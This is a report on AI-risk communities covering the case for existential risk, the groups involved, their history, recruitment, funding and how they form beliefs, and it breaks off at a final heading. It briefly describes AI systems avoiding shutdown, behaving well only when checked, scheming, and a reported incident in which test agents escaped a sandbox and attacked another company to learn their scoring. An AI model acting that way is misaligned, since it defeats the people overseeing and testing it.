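# AI-risk communities: how they form, hold together and persuade outsiders

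## The claims, the people who make them and why they sound strange

AI-risk communities are overlapping groups of people who believe that advanced artificial intelligence (AI) may cause a global catastrophe. They include bloggers, philosophers, charity donors, computer scientists, employees of AI companies, lobbyists and street protesters. Many of them think the risk is existential, meaning that AI could kill every human or permanently ruin humanity's future. This report calls everyone else outsiders, including members of the public, journalists, lawmakers and AI researchers from other traditions. Few outsiders paid attention for about two decades, until the communities gained mass attention within days in September 2026.

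### The argument in steps

*Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) describes two routes to extinction. In the first, people misuse AI or have accidents with it, for instance by creating a new and very lethal pathogen. In the second, AI systems pursue goals of their own that conflict with human interests, and people cannot stop them. This "rogue AI" route is more prominent in the literature and is the one that needs explaining.

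The argument begins with the claim that AI may come to match humans across a wide range of tasks, which researchers call artificial general intelligence (AGI), and may then far surpass them at essentially all cognitive tasks, which they call superintelligence. *A Review of the Evidence for Existential Risk from AI* (2023) sets out the premises of an influential version by the philosopher Joseph Carlsmith. His version doesn't require superintelligence, only systems that beat the best humans at tasks that bring power in today's world, such as scientific research, military and political strategy, engineering and persuasion. He asks whether building such systems will be possible and affordable by 2070.

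An AI system may also end up with a goal its developers did not intend. Developers train a modern system by adjusting it automatically until its behaviour scores well, rather than writing it line by line. They may fail to specify what they want, because human wishes are hard to turn into a precise objective. Or they may specify it correctly and still get a system with a different goal that happened to produce the same behaviour during training. Suppose a game-playing program trains on levels where a coin always lies at the far right. "Get the coin" and "run to the right" would both earn a high score, so only a level with the coin somewhere else would reveal which goal the program had learned.

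Control may then fail. A system can reach almost any goal more easily if it keeps running and has plenty of resources, so a capable planner would tend to avoid shutdown and gather power whatever its final purpose. Harding and Kirk-Giannini (2025), in *What Is AI Safety?*, point out that this argument depends on agency, roughly the ability to take sequences of actions towards distant goals without human supervision. Testing might not catch the problem. The *Review* includes the claim that some systems will know whether they are in training or in use, and such a system could behave well only while someone was checking.

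The last step in the argument is that the systems outmatch humanity and the loss of control is permanent, with extinction as the extreme case. Geoffrey Hinton, a Nobel laureate who helped invent the methods behind current AI, has named engineered viruses, cyberattacks and manipulating people through conversation as ways this could happen, according to International Business Times' *Five Leading AI Experts Warn Superintelligence Could Kill Humans* (2026).

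A sceptic can doubt each of the four steps separately, and the probabilities multiply. Someone who gives each step a 60 per cent chance, assuming that the earlier ones hold, ends up at 0.6 × 0.6 × 0.6 × 0.6, or about 13 per cent. At 80 per cent a step the result is 41 per cent, and at 40 per cent it is below 3 per cent. Moderate differences over each step therefore produce very large differences in p(doom), the communities' shorthand for a person's probability that AI will cause extinction or a comparable catastrophe. People also accept the argument up to different points. Seth Lazar, a philosopher at Johns Hopkins University who used to put AI's more immediate harms first, now thinks that rogue agents could wreak havoc within a year or two. Extinction still seems to him too big a leap, he told the Washington Post, in a report that La Nación published in Spanish as *Durante años advirtieron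 que la IA podría matar a todos los humanos* (2026).

### Why the claims sound strange

Human extinction can, by definition, happen only once and cannot be reversed, so there are no earlier cases to show which precautions work. Campos and Schiff contrast this with environmentalism, whose supporters can count species and measure water quality, in *The AI Extreme Risk Mitigation Philanthropic Sector*.

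Much of the evidence is also argument rather than observation. Tech Policy Press' *Contesting AI Safety* quotes a 1960 essay in which the mathematician Norbert Wiener warned of "the dominance of the machine", long before anyone could build a machine dangerous enough to justify the warning. Some observations now exist. In July 2026 AI agents, programs that act on a computer by themselves, escaped from an isolated environment during a cybersecurity test at OpenAI and attacked another AI company, Hugging Face. SMARTmania's *Šance na vyhynutí lidstva existuje, tvrdí bývalý výzkumník velkých AI laboratoří* recounts that outside investigators found about 700 of some 1,200 agents took part, mainly to learn how the test scored them. The agents pursued a score in a way their developers did not want and got past a barrier to do it. This is relevant to the claims about goals and control, but it does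 not settle whether any system could overpower humanity.

Estimates of p(doom) are judgements, because no one has a frequency from which to calculate it. Hinton, who calls 10 per cent within a decade not unreasonable, adds that "nobody knows how to estimate it". The most quoted figures come from a survey by the research group AI Impacts, which collected its answers in December 2024 and published them in September 2026. Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026) reports that AI Impacts wrote to 19,874 addresses of researchers who had published in leading venues, received 2,052 replies and analysed 1,580. The median estimate of the chance that AI would cause extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of human power was 10 per cent, and the mean was 18 per cent. Headlines often leave out the alternative to extinction, and only about one in ten of those contacted replied.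 The answers also depend heavily on wording. Respondents put even odds on machines doing every task better and more cheaply than humans by 2042, but on the automation of every occupation only by 2098.

Some of the people who warn about AI are also building it, which many outsiders see as hypocrisy or advertising. In *We’re all going to die, but not from AI*, the science writer Philip Ball (2026) says the AI industry itself has imposed the extinction story. Alexander (2026), in *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot*, answers from inside the rationalist community that most of the surveyed researchers are academics, and that Dario Amodei, now head of the AI company Anthropic, was debating the danger in 2013, when he did not work in technology. The date is good evidence that the companies did not invent the worry to sell products, but it does not show whether they profit from it now. Mary Phuong,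 who works at Google DeepMind, herself invites people to be suspicious of her because a laboratory pays her.

### Who makes the claims

Rationalists are the community that grew around the blogs Overcoming Bias and LessWrong and that studies how to reason well. Their core text is a long series of posts by Eliezer Yudkowsky, who also founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), one of the first organisations to work on the risk of human extinction from AI. They value inconvenient truths and like to calculate, even in ethics.

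Effective altruism (EA) is a movement that uses evidence and calculation to decide how to do the most good. It began largely with causes such as malaria nets and deworming. According to *The perils of AI safety’s insularity*, an article in Transformer, EA is a small part of global health work but dominates AI safety. Transformer's own main funder has ties to EA.

Technical safety researchers try to make AI systems act as people intend, to understand their inner workings and to test them for dangerous abilities. Most of this work now happens at AI companies and at non-profits such as Redwood Research, with less at universities. Many of the researchers don't call themselves rationalists or effective altruists, though they may post on LessWrong and rely on EA grants.

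Many of the worried laboratory employees are safety researchers, but some build the systems. Palisade Research, a non-profit, has released filmed interviews with twelve current and former staff of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. Geoffrey Irving, formerly of OpenAI and DeepMind, put the chance of extinction at about 50 per cent. Neel Nanda of DeepMind put it at at least 10 per cent, and said he would leave if he did not believe his work reduced the danger. Palisade acknowledges that it found interviewees through its own contacts and that safety teams are over-represented, so the interviews show the range of views among worried staff but give little evidence of how common worry is.

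Policy organisations such as the Center for AI Safety, the Future of Life Institute and ControlAI take the claims to governments. For a decade, donors mostly funded efforts to persuade elite institutions; The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) describes a recent turn towards the public. Pause activists want AI development to stop, and some demonstrate outside company offices.

One person can move through several of these groups over a career. Paul Christiano led safety work at OpenAI, left to found the non-profit Alignment Research Center and later became head of safety at a US government centre. People from most of the groups can also turn up at the same picnic. Marketplace's *Only in San Francisco* (2026) describes one that drew a couple of dozen people to a San Francisco park, which the organiser chose because it lies between the offices of Anthropic and OpenAI. Skye Gunasekaran, who researches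 AI agents at a software company, called safety an engineering problem. Elliot Callender, who had spent more than a month protesting in front of OpenAI, disagreed strongly and wanted a complete stop. Matthew Khoriaty, who had turned down a job at Amazon for a safety fellowship at a third of the pay, favoured heavy regulation and legal liability.

The AI ethics community is separate from the AI safety community and focuses mainly on present harms such as discrimination, surveillance and labour exploitation. It draws on computing ethics, sociology and law more than on speculation about future machines. Campos and Schiff find common ground between the two communities, for example on privacy, manipulation and independent audits. Harding and Kirk-Giannini go further and argue that research on bias and privacy is AI safety research, although safety researchers often treat it as marginal. Relations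 are still poor, and some critical work, including *Whose Safety?* (2026), ties the safety movement to eugenics.

### From mailing lists to front pages

Yudkowsky founded MIRI in 2000, under another name, to hasten AGI. It turned to AGI's dangers in 2005, after its staff realised that a superintelligence might wipe people out. In those years its members argued on mailing lists with the Oxford philosopher Nick Bostrom, often about transhumanism, which aims to enhance human beings through technology. According to *The Misfit Prodigy*, a large gift to Oxford in 2005 paid for Bostrom's Future of Humanity Institute. LessWrong gave the discussion a public forum at the end of the decade.

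People trying to build AGI had ties to the AI-risk community from early on. Yudkowsky introduced the founders of DeepMind, which started in 2010 with the stated mission of developing AGI, to the man who became its first investor.

Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* brought the argument to a much wider readership in 2014. According to *Activism by the AI Community* (Belfield, 2020), a conference in Puerto Rico in January 2015 led to an open letter calling for safe and beneficial AI, which more than 8,000 people signed. OpenAI was founded in December 2015 as a non-profit that promised to build AGI for the benefit of all. Amodei, who had led safety work there, left after 2020 and set up Anthropic as a competitor.

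OpenAI released the chatbot ChatGPT in November 2022, and the public began to take notice. In 2023, an open letter called for a pause in AI development, Hinton left Google, and a one-sentence statement ranked the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Governments held the first AI Safety Summit that November.

In 2022 Evan Hubinger, then at a little-known non-profit, told a small group in Berkeley that AI might one day kill its creators, and hardly anyone noticed. In September 2026 Hubinger, by then a team leader at Anthropic, responded to his colleague Jacob Coxon's resignation with a post that put the chance of AI killing all humans within a decade above 10 per cent. Tens of millions of people viewed it. Amodei called for slower development the same week, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, agreed.

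### Experts, frames and four kinds of success

Political scientists have a name for groups that turn specialist knowledge into policy. An epistemic community, in Peter Haas's definition, is a network of professionals with recognised expertise in a field and an authoritative claim to knowledge that bears on policy. Its members share beliefs about causes, standards for what counts as valid, and a policy project. Belfield's example is the nuclear weapons scientists and strategists who played a key role in the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty of 1972. He adds, from the work of the political scientist Mai'a Cross, that such networks persuade best when

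- the issue is uncertain and salient;
- they have access to decision-makers;
- respected data exist and the community's aims fit existing institutions;
- policy is at an early or technocratic stage;
- they are more credible and united than their rivals.

Belfield applied the idea to AI researchers in general, and *Field building and the epistemic culture of AI safety* applies it to AI safety in particular. The field clearly has shared beliefs and a policy project, but its claim to recognised expertise is weaker. Only a minority of the people at MIRI and the Future of Humanity Institute had a background in technical AI research, and the AI professor David Krueger told Transformer that until quite recently most academics thought the whole field "very fringe". Hinton and other researchers of his standing have since given the field more credibility, though answering a survey or signing a letter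 does not make someone an expert on extinction.

A frame is the aspect of an issue that a message puts first. Gunasekaran and Callender both want at least to slow the AI race, but they use different frames. She argues from hacking incidents and cyber espionage that have already happened, "without even talking about the end of the world", while he argues from the risk of extinction.

Whether either of them persuades anyone depends on which of four outcomes is measured. The first is changed belief. *Most Americans Fear AI Extinction* (2026), a post on the blog SmarterArticles, reports an October 2025 YouGov survey of 1,770 American adults in which 53 per cent thought it at least somewhat likely that AI would destroy humanity. People can believe this and still rank the issue low among their concerns, which is called low salience. *Feel powerless about AI risk?*, a campaigning piece from the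 EA careers organisation 80,000 Hours, acknowledges that large majorities already find AI's advance dangerously fast but do not yet treat it as extremely important.

Public commitment is different again because it ties a person's name to a position. The Center for AI Safety published its one-sentence *Statement on AI Extinction Risk* in 2023 because the drafters thought people found it hard to speak openly about the most severe risks. Senator Bernie Sanders also made a public commitment when he announced in September 2026 that he would introduce a bill to ban superintelligence. A change in policy would be the law itself, a treaty or an enforced company rule. A legislator can vote for such a law out of concern about jobs or hacking without believing that AI might kill everyone.

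## How people are recruited and who pays

Many people who work full-time on AI risk first read or heard about it, then joined a student group or short course, then did a research fellowship, and then got a job. Philanthropists pay for most of these steps, and one funder, Coefficient Giving, provides most of the money. Critics doubt that the programmes bring in many people who would not have come anyway. They also doubt that people who depend on so few donors are free to disagree with those donors.

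### From first contact to a job

People usually first encounter these communities through something free. Yudkowsky's long fan fiction *Harry Potter and the Methods of Rationality*, whose hero applies scientific reasoning to magic, led many readers to LessWrong. 80,000 Hours makes a podcast, and BlueDot Impact, a non-profit that trains people for AI safety work, has a free 90-minute course. The news now brings people in too. Kairos (2026), an organisation that supports student groups and runs training programmes, finds that many applicants mention the Hugging Face attack or Claude Mythos, a powerful Anthropic model.

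Student groups are the most organised way of introducing people to AI-risk communities. Open Philanthropy (renamed Coefficient Giving in 2025) funded most university AI safety groups directly before handing the job to Kairos, which gives student organisers money and a mentor. The programme has grown from 15 organisers a semester to more than 100.

The next step is an introductory course. The best-documented one is the AI alignment course that BlueDot Impact ran in 2022, at about £440 a student. It offered places to 342 of its 450 applicants. BlueDot did not know who attended or did the reading, and the number who dropped out is unknown. About two years later, 123 of the 342 were working roughly full-time on AI safety. Some of the others may never have wanted to.

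People who want to go further can get career advice from 80,000 Hours, which also runs a job board and sometimes suggests candidates to employers. BlueDot offers grants of $20,000 to $200,000 to people who want to leave their jobs and move into the field.

Selection becomes much stricter at the fellowship stage. La Nación reports that the small Berkeley audience that heard Hubinger's warning in 2022 was on such a fellowship. MATS, one of the best known, places about 120 fellows with about 100 mentors in each round. About 2,200 people applied for summer 2026 (MATS, 2026). They first described their background and motivation, and a language model screened out those who clearly fell short. Language models then scored the rest. For the "empirical" track, which is largely experimental, research skills counted for 50 per cent of the score, technical execution for 35 per cent and soft skills for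 15 per cent. Applicants whose experience was far from their chosen topics lost 40 per cent of their research score. About 600 people then applied to particular mentors, who ranked them, and about 120 received offers, roughly one in eighteen of the original applicants.

SPAR, a larger research programme that Kairos runs, received 6,000 applications for its latest round, up from 2,400 six months earlier. It expects to accept well over 500 applicants.

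Finishing a fellowship does not guarantee a job. In late 2025 MATS interviewed 23 hiring managers, research leads and funders, and found that there were too few senior researchers to supervise beginners. Organisations therefore hire only the few juniors who can work with almost no supervision. Kairos thinks the scarcest people are now generalists who can run projects and organisations, and it advertises such jobs at $105,000 to $145,000, or up to $200,000 in the San Francisco Bay Area.

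Some recruits end up building the kind of systems that worried them. When MATS surveyed its earlier alumni, three said they were working on AI capabilities. Two of those described working at Anthropic on pretraining, the main stage of building a model.

### How many people work in the field

The usual figures for full-time AI safety workers are 400 in 2022 and 1,100 in 2025. They come from two posts on the communities' own forums, *Estimating the Current and Future Number of AI Safety Researchers* (2022) and its sequel, *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* (2025). The sequel identified AI safety organisations, partly with an AI research tool, and used their websites to estimate how many people at each worked on the subject. The result was about 600 technical workers, up from 300, and about 500 in policy, advocacy and other non-technical work, up from 100. An exponential curve fitted to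 the number of technical workers since 2010 grows by 21 per cent a year.

These estimates are rough, with errors in both directions. A reader from the Center for Human-Compatible AI in Berkeley pointed out that the post counts employees of organisations that call themselves AI safety organisations, which leaves out many academics. He put his own centre's technical staff at 18, while the post listed 10. A reader at a Cambridge centre listed with 25 people thought perhaps a quarter of them belonged in the count. The technical list also includes Apart Research twice.

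The non-technical figure is even harder to interpret. It includes staff at the Ada Lovelace Institute and the AI Now Institute, which fit better in the AI ethics community. Nearly 300 of the 489 people on the list work at organisations that already existed in 2022, so part of the apparent fivefold growth probably comes from a more complete list.

No comparable count for 2026 seems to exist, but the field has kept growing. Kairos, for example, went from three staff in January to twelve. The field is still small compared with the AI industry. One reader of the 2025 count estimated from company headcounts that the number of people making AI more capable grows by 30 to 40 per cent a year. Olson (2026) wrote in *Anthropic, OpenAI Talk Safety. Headcounts Don’t* that the people focused on making AI safe might fit on one transatlantic flight.

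### Whether the programmes change careers

BlueDot's course shows how a conversion rate can mislead. Only 18 of its 342 students were working on AI safety when BlueDot accepted them, and the share later rose from 5 per cent to about 36 per cent. But 85 of the 105 newcomers to the field had already said in their applications that they wanted to work in it. BlueDot claims that it helped these 85 enter the field sooner and changed the direction of most of the other 20, who had expressed no interest in such a career. If so, the course redirected at most 6 per cent of its students, at a cost of roughly £7,500 per person redirected. That would still be cheap, but the estimate relies on BlueDot's comparison of old application forms with a later survey.

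Thomas-Walters (2026), in *Do AI safety talent programmes work?*, audited 17 programmes and found that none had published a comparison of its participants with similar people who did not take part. Only two gave the response rate for the surveys behind their claims. BlueDot now advertises that 25 per cent of graduates find "impactful roles" within six months, but does not define these roles or say how many graduates it counted. Jamie Bernardi, who helped run the 2022 course, has written that "people take your course because they're already interested in the topic".

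MATS publishes more about its outcomes than most programmes. In its alumni survey, which 46 per cent answered, 78 per cent said that their publication "possibly" or "probably" would not have happened without the programme. But 30 per cent said they would have taken part without a stipend, and such keen people might well have entered the field anyway. A later MATS survey suggests that the programme works partly as a credential. Respondents most often named better research or technical skill as a benefit, with 32 mentions, but 30 named a stronger CV, 24 professional connections and 21 a mentor's reference.

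Thomas-Walters proposes a regression discontinuity as a cheap test of whether a programme leads people to work in AI safety. Programmes score their applicants and accept those above a cutoff. People just above and just below it are probably about equally able, since early ratings of junior researchers predict their later performance poorly. If many more of those just above the cutoff than of those just below are working in AI safety eighteen months later, the programme probably caused the difference. Researchers could find most outcomes on LinkedIn, though they would have to pool several programmes to get enough people.

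Ryan Kidd of MATS replied that the programme mainly tries to get strong people into the field sooner. He fears that choosing fellows at random, as another reader had suggested, would waste volunteer mentors' time when only a few years are left before AGI. This is a fair objection to a randomised trial, but not to Thomas-Walters's design, which uses past decisions and would not change who gets in. A reader who works with ML4Good, another training programme, made a better objection. He or she said that its courses exist mostly for the best three participants, and that a comparison around the cutoff would not measure the effect on them. Thomas-Walters answered that such people are also the most likely to succeed without help, but neither side has data on this.

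A programme can also place someone without adding anyone to the field, because the employer might have hired somebody equally good. Thomas-Walters found that only 80,000 Hours came close to addressing this, by reporting 15 placements in which the employer was not otherwise considering the candidate. This matters more as the number of trainees rises. Thomas-Walters cites an estimate that research programmes will graduate 2,000 to 2,500 fellows in 2026, about twice the field's entire workforce in the 2025 count.

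### Who pays

Coefficient Giving gets most of its money from Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna. According to its *We’re Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* (2026), it committed $168 million to technical safety, security and field-building in 2024 and $351 million in 2025, and expects to commit more than $1 billion in 2026. It committed $352 million in August 2026 alone, slightly more than in all of 2025. Its largest AI safety grant ever, $160 million, went to a new research organisation led by Geoffrey Irving. Kairos received $50 million for two years.

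*AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (2026) compares the main donors. Its figures are best guesses and may count some money twice. They also use a slightly different definition of AI safety from Coefficient's own figures.

| Funder | Source of the money | 2025 | Expected in 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving | mainly Moskovitz and Tuna | $400M | $1B |
| Longview Philanthropy | wealthy donors whom it advises | $60M | $350M |
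| OpenAI Foundation | a large stake in OpenAI | $0 | $250M |
| Macroscopic | a Swiss non-profit that also invests | $30M | $100M |
| Survival and Flourishing Fund | Jaan Tallinn, co-founder of Skype | $35M | $30M |
| Schmidt Sciences | Eric and Wendy Schmidt | $10M | $20M |

By these figures, counting the smaller funders on the list, Coefficient provided nearly three quarters of the money in 2025 and will provide a little over half in 2026.

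The field briefly had a second very large donor. Sam Bankman-Fried, who ran the cryptocurrency exchange FTX, had taken up "earning to give", the EA idea of getting rich in order to donate. In early 2022 his FTX Future Fund promised to give away at least $100 million within a year, much of it to reduce existential risks. FTX collapsed that November, when it could not return its customers' deposits. The fund's staff resigned, recipients lost money they had been counting on, and the bankruptcy estate later sought repayment from some of them. A jury convicted Bankman-Fried of fraud in 2023.

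The FTX scandal hurt effective altruism most, because its leaders had held up Sam Bankman-Fried as a model donor. Critics asked whether a habit of calculating the greatest good had made it easier for him to gamble with other people's money. The harm to AI safety in particular is hard to judge, because OpenAI released ChatGPT in the same month and public interest in AI rose just as effective altruism's reputation fell. The financial effect is clearer, since AI safety became more dependent on Open Philanthropy.

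The next large source of money may be the AI companies' own staff. Fortune (2026) reported in January that all seven Anthropic co-founders have pledged to give away 80 per cent of their wealth. Forbes then estimated each co-founder's wealth at about $3.7 billion, which would make the pledges worth about $21 billion. That estimate did not allow for talks that valued the company at $350 billion, and by June the valuation was $965 billion, according to Fortune (2026). Much of this money could go to other causes. In *What the Anthropic IPO Could Mean for Shrimp Welfare*, Woo describes many kinds of charities preparing for it, including some that care for wild animals. Still, in *Anthropic employees say they’ll give away billions. Where will it go?*, Transformer expects effective altruism to have an outsized influence on where the money goes. Dario Amodei and at least two colleagues have publicly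 promised a tenth of their income to "effective charities".

### Whether the money buys agreement

La Nación reports that rich technology donors spent hundreds of millions of dollars over the past decade, which spread AI safety ideas among elites in universities, government and the media. Money can have this effect without changing anyone's mind. If donors pay people who already fear extinction, those people can write, teach and lobby full time, while equally able sceptics need other jobs. Outsiders who look for full-time experts on the question will then find mostly believers. The more serious charge is that people change their opinions or hide their doubts to get or keep a grant.

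There is good evidence that some programmes select people for their beliefs. Kairos counts about 80 people who took full-time jobs after its programmes, including only jobs at organisations it considers "mission-aligned". It also plans a scheme for "highly mission-aligned" founders. The evidence is less clear for MATS. Its scoring formula does not include opinions about extinction, but the mentors who make the final choice may well prefer people who share their concerns.

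The evidence that grants change opinions is circumstantial. An organisation that falls out with Coefficient has few other sources of large grants. A typical Coefficient grant now needs only one person to approve it besides the staff member who investigated it, so recipients have strong reasons to stay on good terms with a handful of people. Kairos thanks Coefficient for "substantially shaping" the strategy behind its new plans. This shows that Coefficient influenced what Kairos does, but not that anyone at Kairos changed their mind about the danger of AI.

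Defenders reply that the belief often came before the money. Yudkowsky was writing about the dangers of AGI in the early 2000s, long before the large grants began. Of the 105 people who entered the field after BlueDot's course, 85 had wanted to do so before taking it, and nearly a third of the MATS alumni surveyed would have worked unpaid. This is quite strong evidence against the idea that most recruits hold their views for a salary, but weaker evidence about the community as a whole, because donors also pay for the student groups and websites where many recruits first met the argument.

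Funders have paid critics too. In 2023 Open Philanthropy held an essay contest with $225,000 in prizes for work that might change its views on AI risk. One of the top prizes went to an essay arguing that financial markets did not expect transformative AI soon. Another winning essay argued that AI systems were very unlikely to deceive their developers by default. But a prize does not support a sceptic for a whole career, and the total prize money was about one seven-hundredth of the grant to Irving's organisation.

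The comparison Thomas-Walters wants for careers would also work for beliefs. Researchers could ask applicants just above and just below a fellowship's cutoff for their p(doom) when they apply and again two years later. If the two groups started out alike and only the fellows grew more worried, the fellowship would have changed their minds, though researchers could not tell from the survey whether the arguments or the money caused the change.

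Wealth from AI companies could push opinion the other way. Tallinn, Moskovitz, Eric Schmidt and the non-profit now called Macroscopic all invested in Anthropic's first funding round in 2021, so several of the field's main donors have had a financial interest in a company the field is supposed to criticise. Anthropic's leaders seem to worry about how money affects their staff. According to Fortune (2026), the company now reportedly asks job candidates how they would feel if it gave up its AI ambitions for safety reasons and its shares became worthless. One candidate admitted they would not be happy.

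## How shared beliefs are formed and checked inside

People who join an AI-risk community tend to encounter its arguments, members and job market at about the same time. A student who finds the case for AI risk convincing can soon have friends who agree, a forum to argue on and a chance of a fellowship. This overlap helps members work fast and build on one another's ideas. It also makes their agreement hard to interpret, because they may have checked an argument independently or all learned it from the same few writers.

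### AI safety's epistemic culture

Shazeda Ahmed and four colleagues studied how the AI safety community forms and checks its shared beliefs in *Field-building and the epistemic culture of AI safety* (2024). An epistemic culture is the practices a group uses to produce knowledge and decide what to accept as knowledge. Medicine, for example, gives great weight to randomised trials, and mathematics relies on proofs.

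In an interview with Hendrix (2024), in *Resisting AI and the Consolidation of Power*, Ahmed said that the project began in 2022, when Sam Bankman-Fried's money seemed likely to give a small, close-knit group much more influence. The researchers started with the grants of his FTX Future Fund and went on to examine four "sites" where the community does its work:

- online community-building, which covers web forums and career advice;
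- forecasting, which covers estimates of when powerful AI will arrive and what it will do (the scenario *AI 2027* is a later example);
- research papers on AI safety, many of which appear on forums without peer review;
- prize competitions, in which donors pay for good answers to questions they have chosen.

Ahmed and her colleagues argue that building the community and producing knowledge reinforce each other. In their hypothetical example, a computer science student joins a campus group, reads Bostrom's *Superintelligence* and follows the forums, then takes a job building language models and spends evenings reading safety research posted by other members. Career advice and student groups bring in people who write papers and forecasts. Those papers and forecasts give the next students something to read and a reason to think the work is urgent. Members who move into companies, universities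 and policy organisations take the ideas with them.

People can also take part without accepting the beliefs. Ahmed told Hendrix that the Future Fund paid for some computer science professors to take a semester off teaching, and that the professors saw the money as just another grant. Other people wore effective altruist merchandise and told Ahmed they liked the community but didn't agree with all its ideas. Princeton CITP, a technology policy centre, announced a related project alongside this one. It looked at the everyday work of people who study alignment, the problem of making AI systems pursue the goals people want.

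The study makes a good case that this loop exists, but it gives little evidence on whether the loop produces false beliefs. It describes one community qualitatively, and its authors chose not to examine parallel ones in depth. Academic economists also train their own students, hire them and review one another's papers. Like-minded people reviewed the paper itself, a practice critics dislike in AI safety. Jenna Burrell, who edited the journal issue with Jacob Metcalf, told Hendrix that the contributors reviewed each other's work, some of which other venues had turned down. Metcalf said earlier reviewers had found such papers too negative about computer science and had discouraged authors from writing about power.

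Ahmed's paper does not seem to have troubled LessWrong readers much. One complained that the introduction was hard to read and its main point hard to find. But some insiders had already reached a similar view. *Big Picture AI Safety* (2024) reports that eight of 17 AI safety experts, all interviewed before Ahmed's paper came out, said the field was too insular.

### How a claim gains standing

A new claim in AI-risk communities often starts as a post on LessWrong, where moderators check every newcomer's first contribution and users vote posts up or down. According to *From Paperclips to Bombs*, a study of 884 LessWrong posts about AI risk, a vote counts for more if the voter has more "karma", the points earned from other users' votes. A claim that established members like will therefore reach more readers than one that only newcomers like. This works well if the established members are good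 judges, but it will also spread any blind spot they share. In the site's 2023 survey, which only a small share of users answered, the median age was 29, 89 per cent of respondents were male at birth and over half worked in computing.

The comments are the main check at this stage. They are often long and detailed, and arrive much sooner than a journal's reviews. If the claim survives this criticism, a respected member may cite it in a post or paper. It may also appear on the AI Alignment Forum, a more selective offshoot of LessWrong. Transformer reports that authors get in by earning "significant trust" from existing members, and that working on alignment professionally is not enough. People may then give the claim a probability, or mention it as a reason for their p(doom). Finally, someone puts it on a course reading list.

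A claim can lose its caveats when it moves from a post to a syllabus, because students may never see the comments under the original. *Ideas for improving epistemics in AI safety outreach*, a post from inside the community, describes members of reading groups who skim the texts, notice that they are confused and still leave believing the conclusions. Four of the 17 interviewees thought that too many people in AI safety defer to a few leaders. Alex Turner, a researcher who complained of "hero worship", gave an example from *Superintelligence*. Bostrom warned against reinforcement learning, which trains a system by rewarding it, because the system would come to want the reward itself. Turner thinks this may be true of some systems, but that it is a mistake to treat it as inherent to the method.

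Academic peer review could catch some of these errors, but many safety researchers avoid it. Marius Hobbhahn, who runs the non-profit Apollo Research, told Transformer that even the fastest conferences take about three months, which is a long time in AI. Overworked reviewers in computer science also increasingly use ChatGPT to write their reviews. These are good reasons to share a result before submitting it to a conference, but weaker reasons never to submit it. The AI professor David Krueger heard some worse reasons when he asked researchers outside universities why they didn't publish in the usual venues. They said that they already worked with everyone they wanted to talk to, that they didn't know how to write such papers, or that they were busy and nobody wanted to.

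Skipping outside review has caused some visible problems. Researchers in natural language processing told the publication Transformer that newcomers from AI safety keep rediscovering existing methods. Another group of researchers has criticised work on "scheming", in which an AI system secretly pursues its own goals. They compare it with experiments some fifty years ago in which scientists who hoped to teach apes language read too much into the animals' behaviour. A small, overlapping set of authors who already expected AGI soon wrote most of the scheming papers. The critics take scheming seriously as a risk and want stricter evidence for it.

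### What jargon and p(doom) make easier, and what they hide

Specialist terms save time. A person who writes "x-risk" doesn't have to explain again that extinction is not the only kind of permanent catastrophe. But two interviewees said that such terms put newcomers off and make the community sound like a cult. A familiar term can also hide an assumption. Gillian Hadfield, another interviewee, objected to AI researchers talking about "human values" as if everyone could agree on a list of them. Social scientists would say that norms arise from how people deal with one another, and keep changing as they do.

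Asking for someone's p(doom), their estimate of the probability that AI will cause a catastrophe, makes it harder for them to be vague. Two people who both call AI "very dangerous" may find that one means 2 per cent and the other 60 per cent, and can then look for the step in the argument where they disagree.

Two people who both give a p(doom) of 10 per cent may be thinking of different events. Daniel Filan, one of the interviewees, described a future in which AI systems run the world and keep humans on a reserve the size of Australia. Under a common definition this is an existential catastrophe, because humanity has lost most of its future, even if nobody has died. Nora Belrose gave AI takeover about 1 per cent and extreme, permanent inequality about 5 per cent. Her p(doom) is therefore about 1 per cent, or about 6 per cent if such inequality counts as doom. The number also doesn't show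 what period the forecast covers, or whether people worked it out themselves or adjusted it towards what their friends say. Many interviewees had little confidence in their own figures and complained that the question was unhelpful.

A stated p(doom) can also show that the speaker belongs. *Against EA Community Received Wisdom on Practical Sociological Questions* criticises effective altruists for trusting their own consensus and forum too much. Before making the case, its author says that most of their recent friends are effective altruists, and that they work on technical safety because they put the chance of AI killing everyone above 10 per cent. The author evidently expected readers to listen more carefully to a critic who shared their worry.

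### When five reports are really one

Agreement among informed people is normally evidence, but its strength depends on how they came to agree. Suppose someone gives a claim a 1 per cent chance of being true, or odds of 1 to 99. Five people then tell this person that the claim is true, and each would be three times as likely to say so if it were true as if it were false. Statisticians call this a likelihood ratio of 3, and each independent report multiplies the odds by that amount.

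If each independent report triples the odds, five multiply them by 3⁵, or 243. Odds of 1 to 99 become 243 to 99, a probability of about 71 per cent. If four of the people are only repeating the first, there is only one independent report, and the odds become 3 to 99, or about 3 per cent.

| Independent sources among the five reports | Probability that the claim is true |
|---|---|
| 1 | 3% |
| 2 | 8% |
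| 3 | 21% |
| 4 | 45% |
| 5 | 71% |

Real communities usually fall between the extremes. Someone who heard an argument from Yudkowsky, looked hard for a mistake and found none has added some evidence, though less than someone who had the idea independently.

Selection into a field can mislead outsiders even when its experts formed their views independently. Suppose ten people examine the claim separately. Five accept it and five reject it on equally strong evidence, so their reports cancel out and the probability should stay at 1 per cent. But if only the five who accept it go on to work on the problem full-time, an outsider who consults the full-time experts will hear five independent reports in favour and none against, and will arrive at 71 per cent.

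Several kinds of evidence would help show which case a community is in. Researchers could ask newcomers for an estimate before they have seen anyone else's, and again a year later. If the estimates start far apart and then gather around the figure a few leaders give, the newcomers are probably deferring. Researchers could also watch what happens when an influential argument turns out to be wrong. People who relied on it should become less worried, while those with separate reasons should hardly change their views. To deal with selection, researchers would need to find people who looked into the question and left, and ask them why.

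The evidence so far is mixed on whether people in these communities form their beliefs independently. The interviewer in *Big Picture AI Safety* asked people to answer from their own understanding and not defer to others. They described quite different catastrophes, including takeover by AI, extreme inequality, a collapse of trust in institutions and a gradual loss of human control, so they were not all repeating one story. But several of them rejected the older theoretical arguments of Yudkowsky and Bostrom and were still worried. They may have found better reasons since, or their worry may have outlasted the arguments that first caused it.

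### What insiders disagree about

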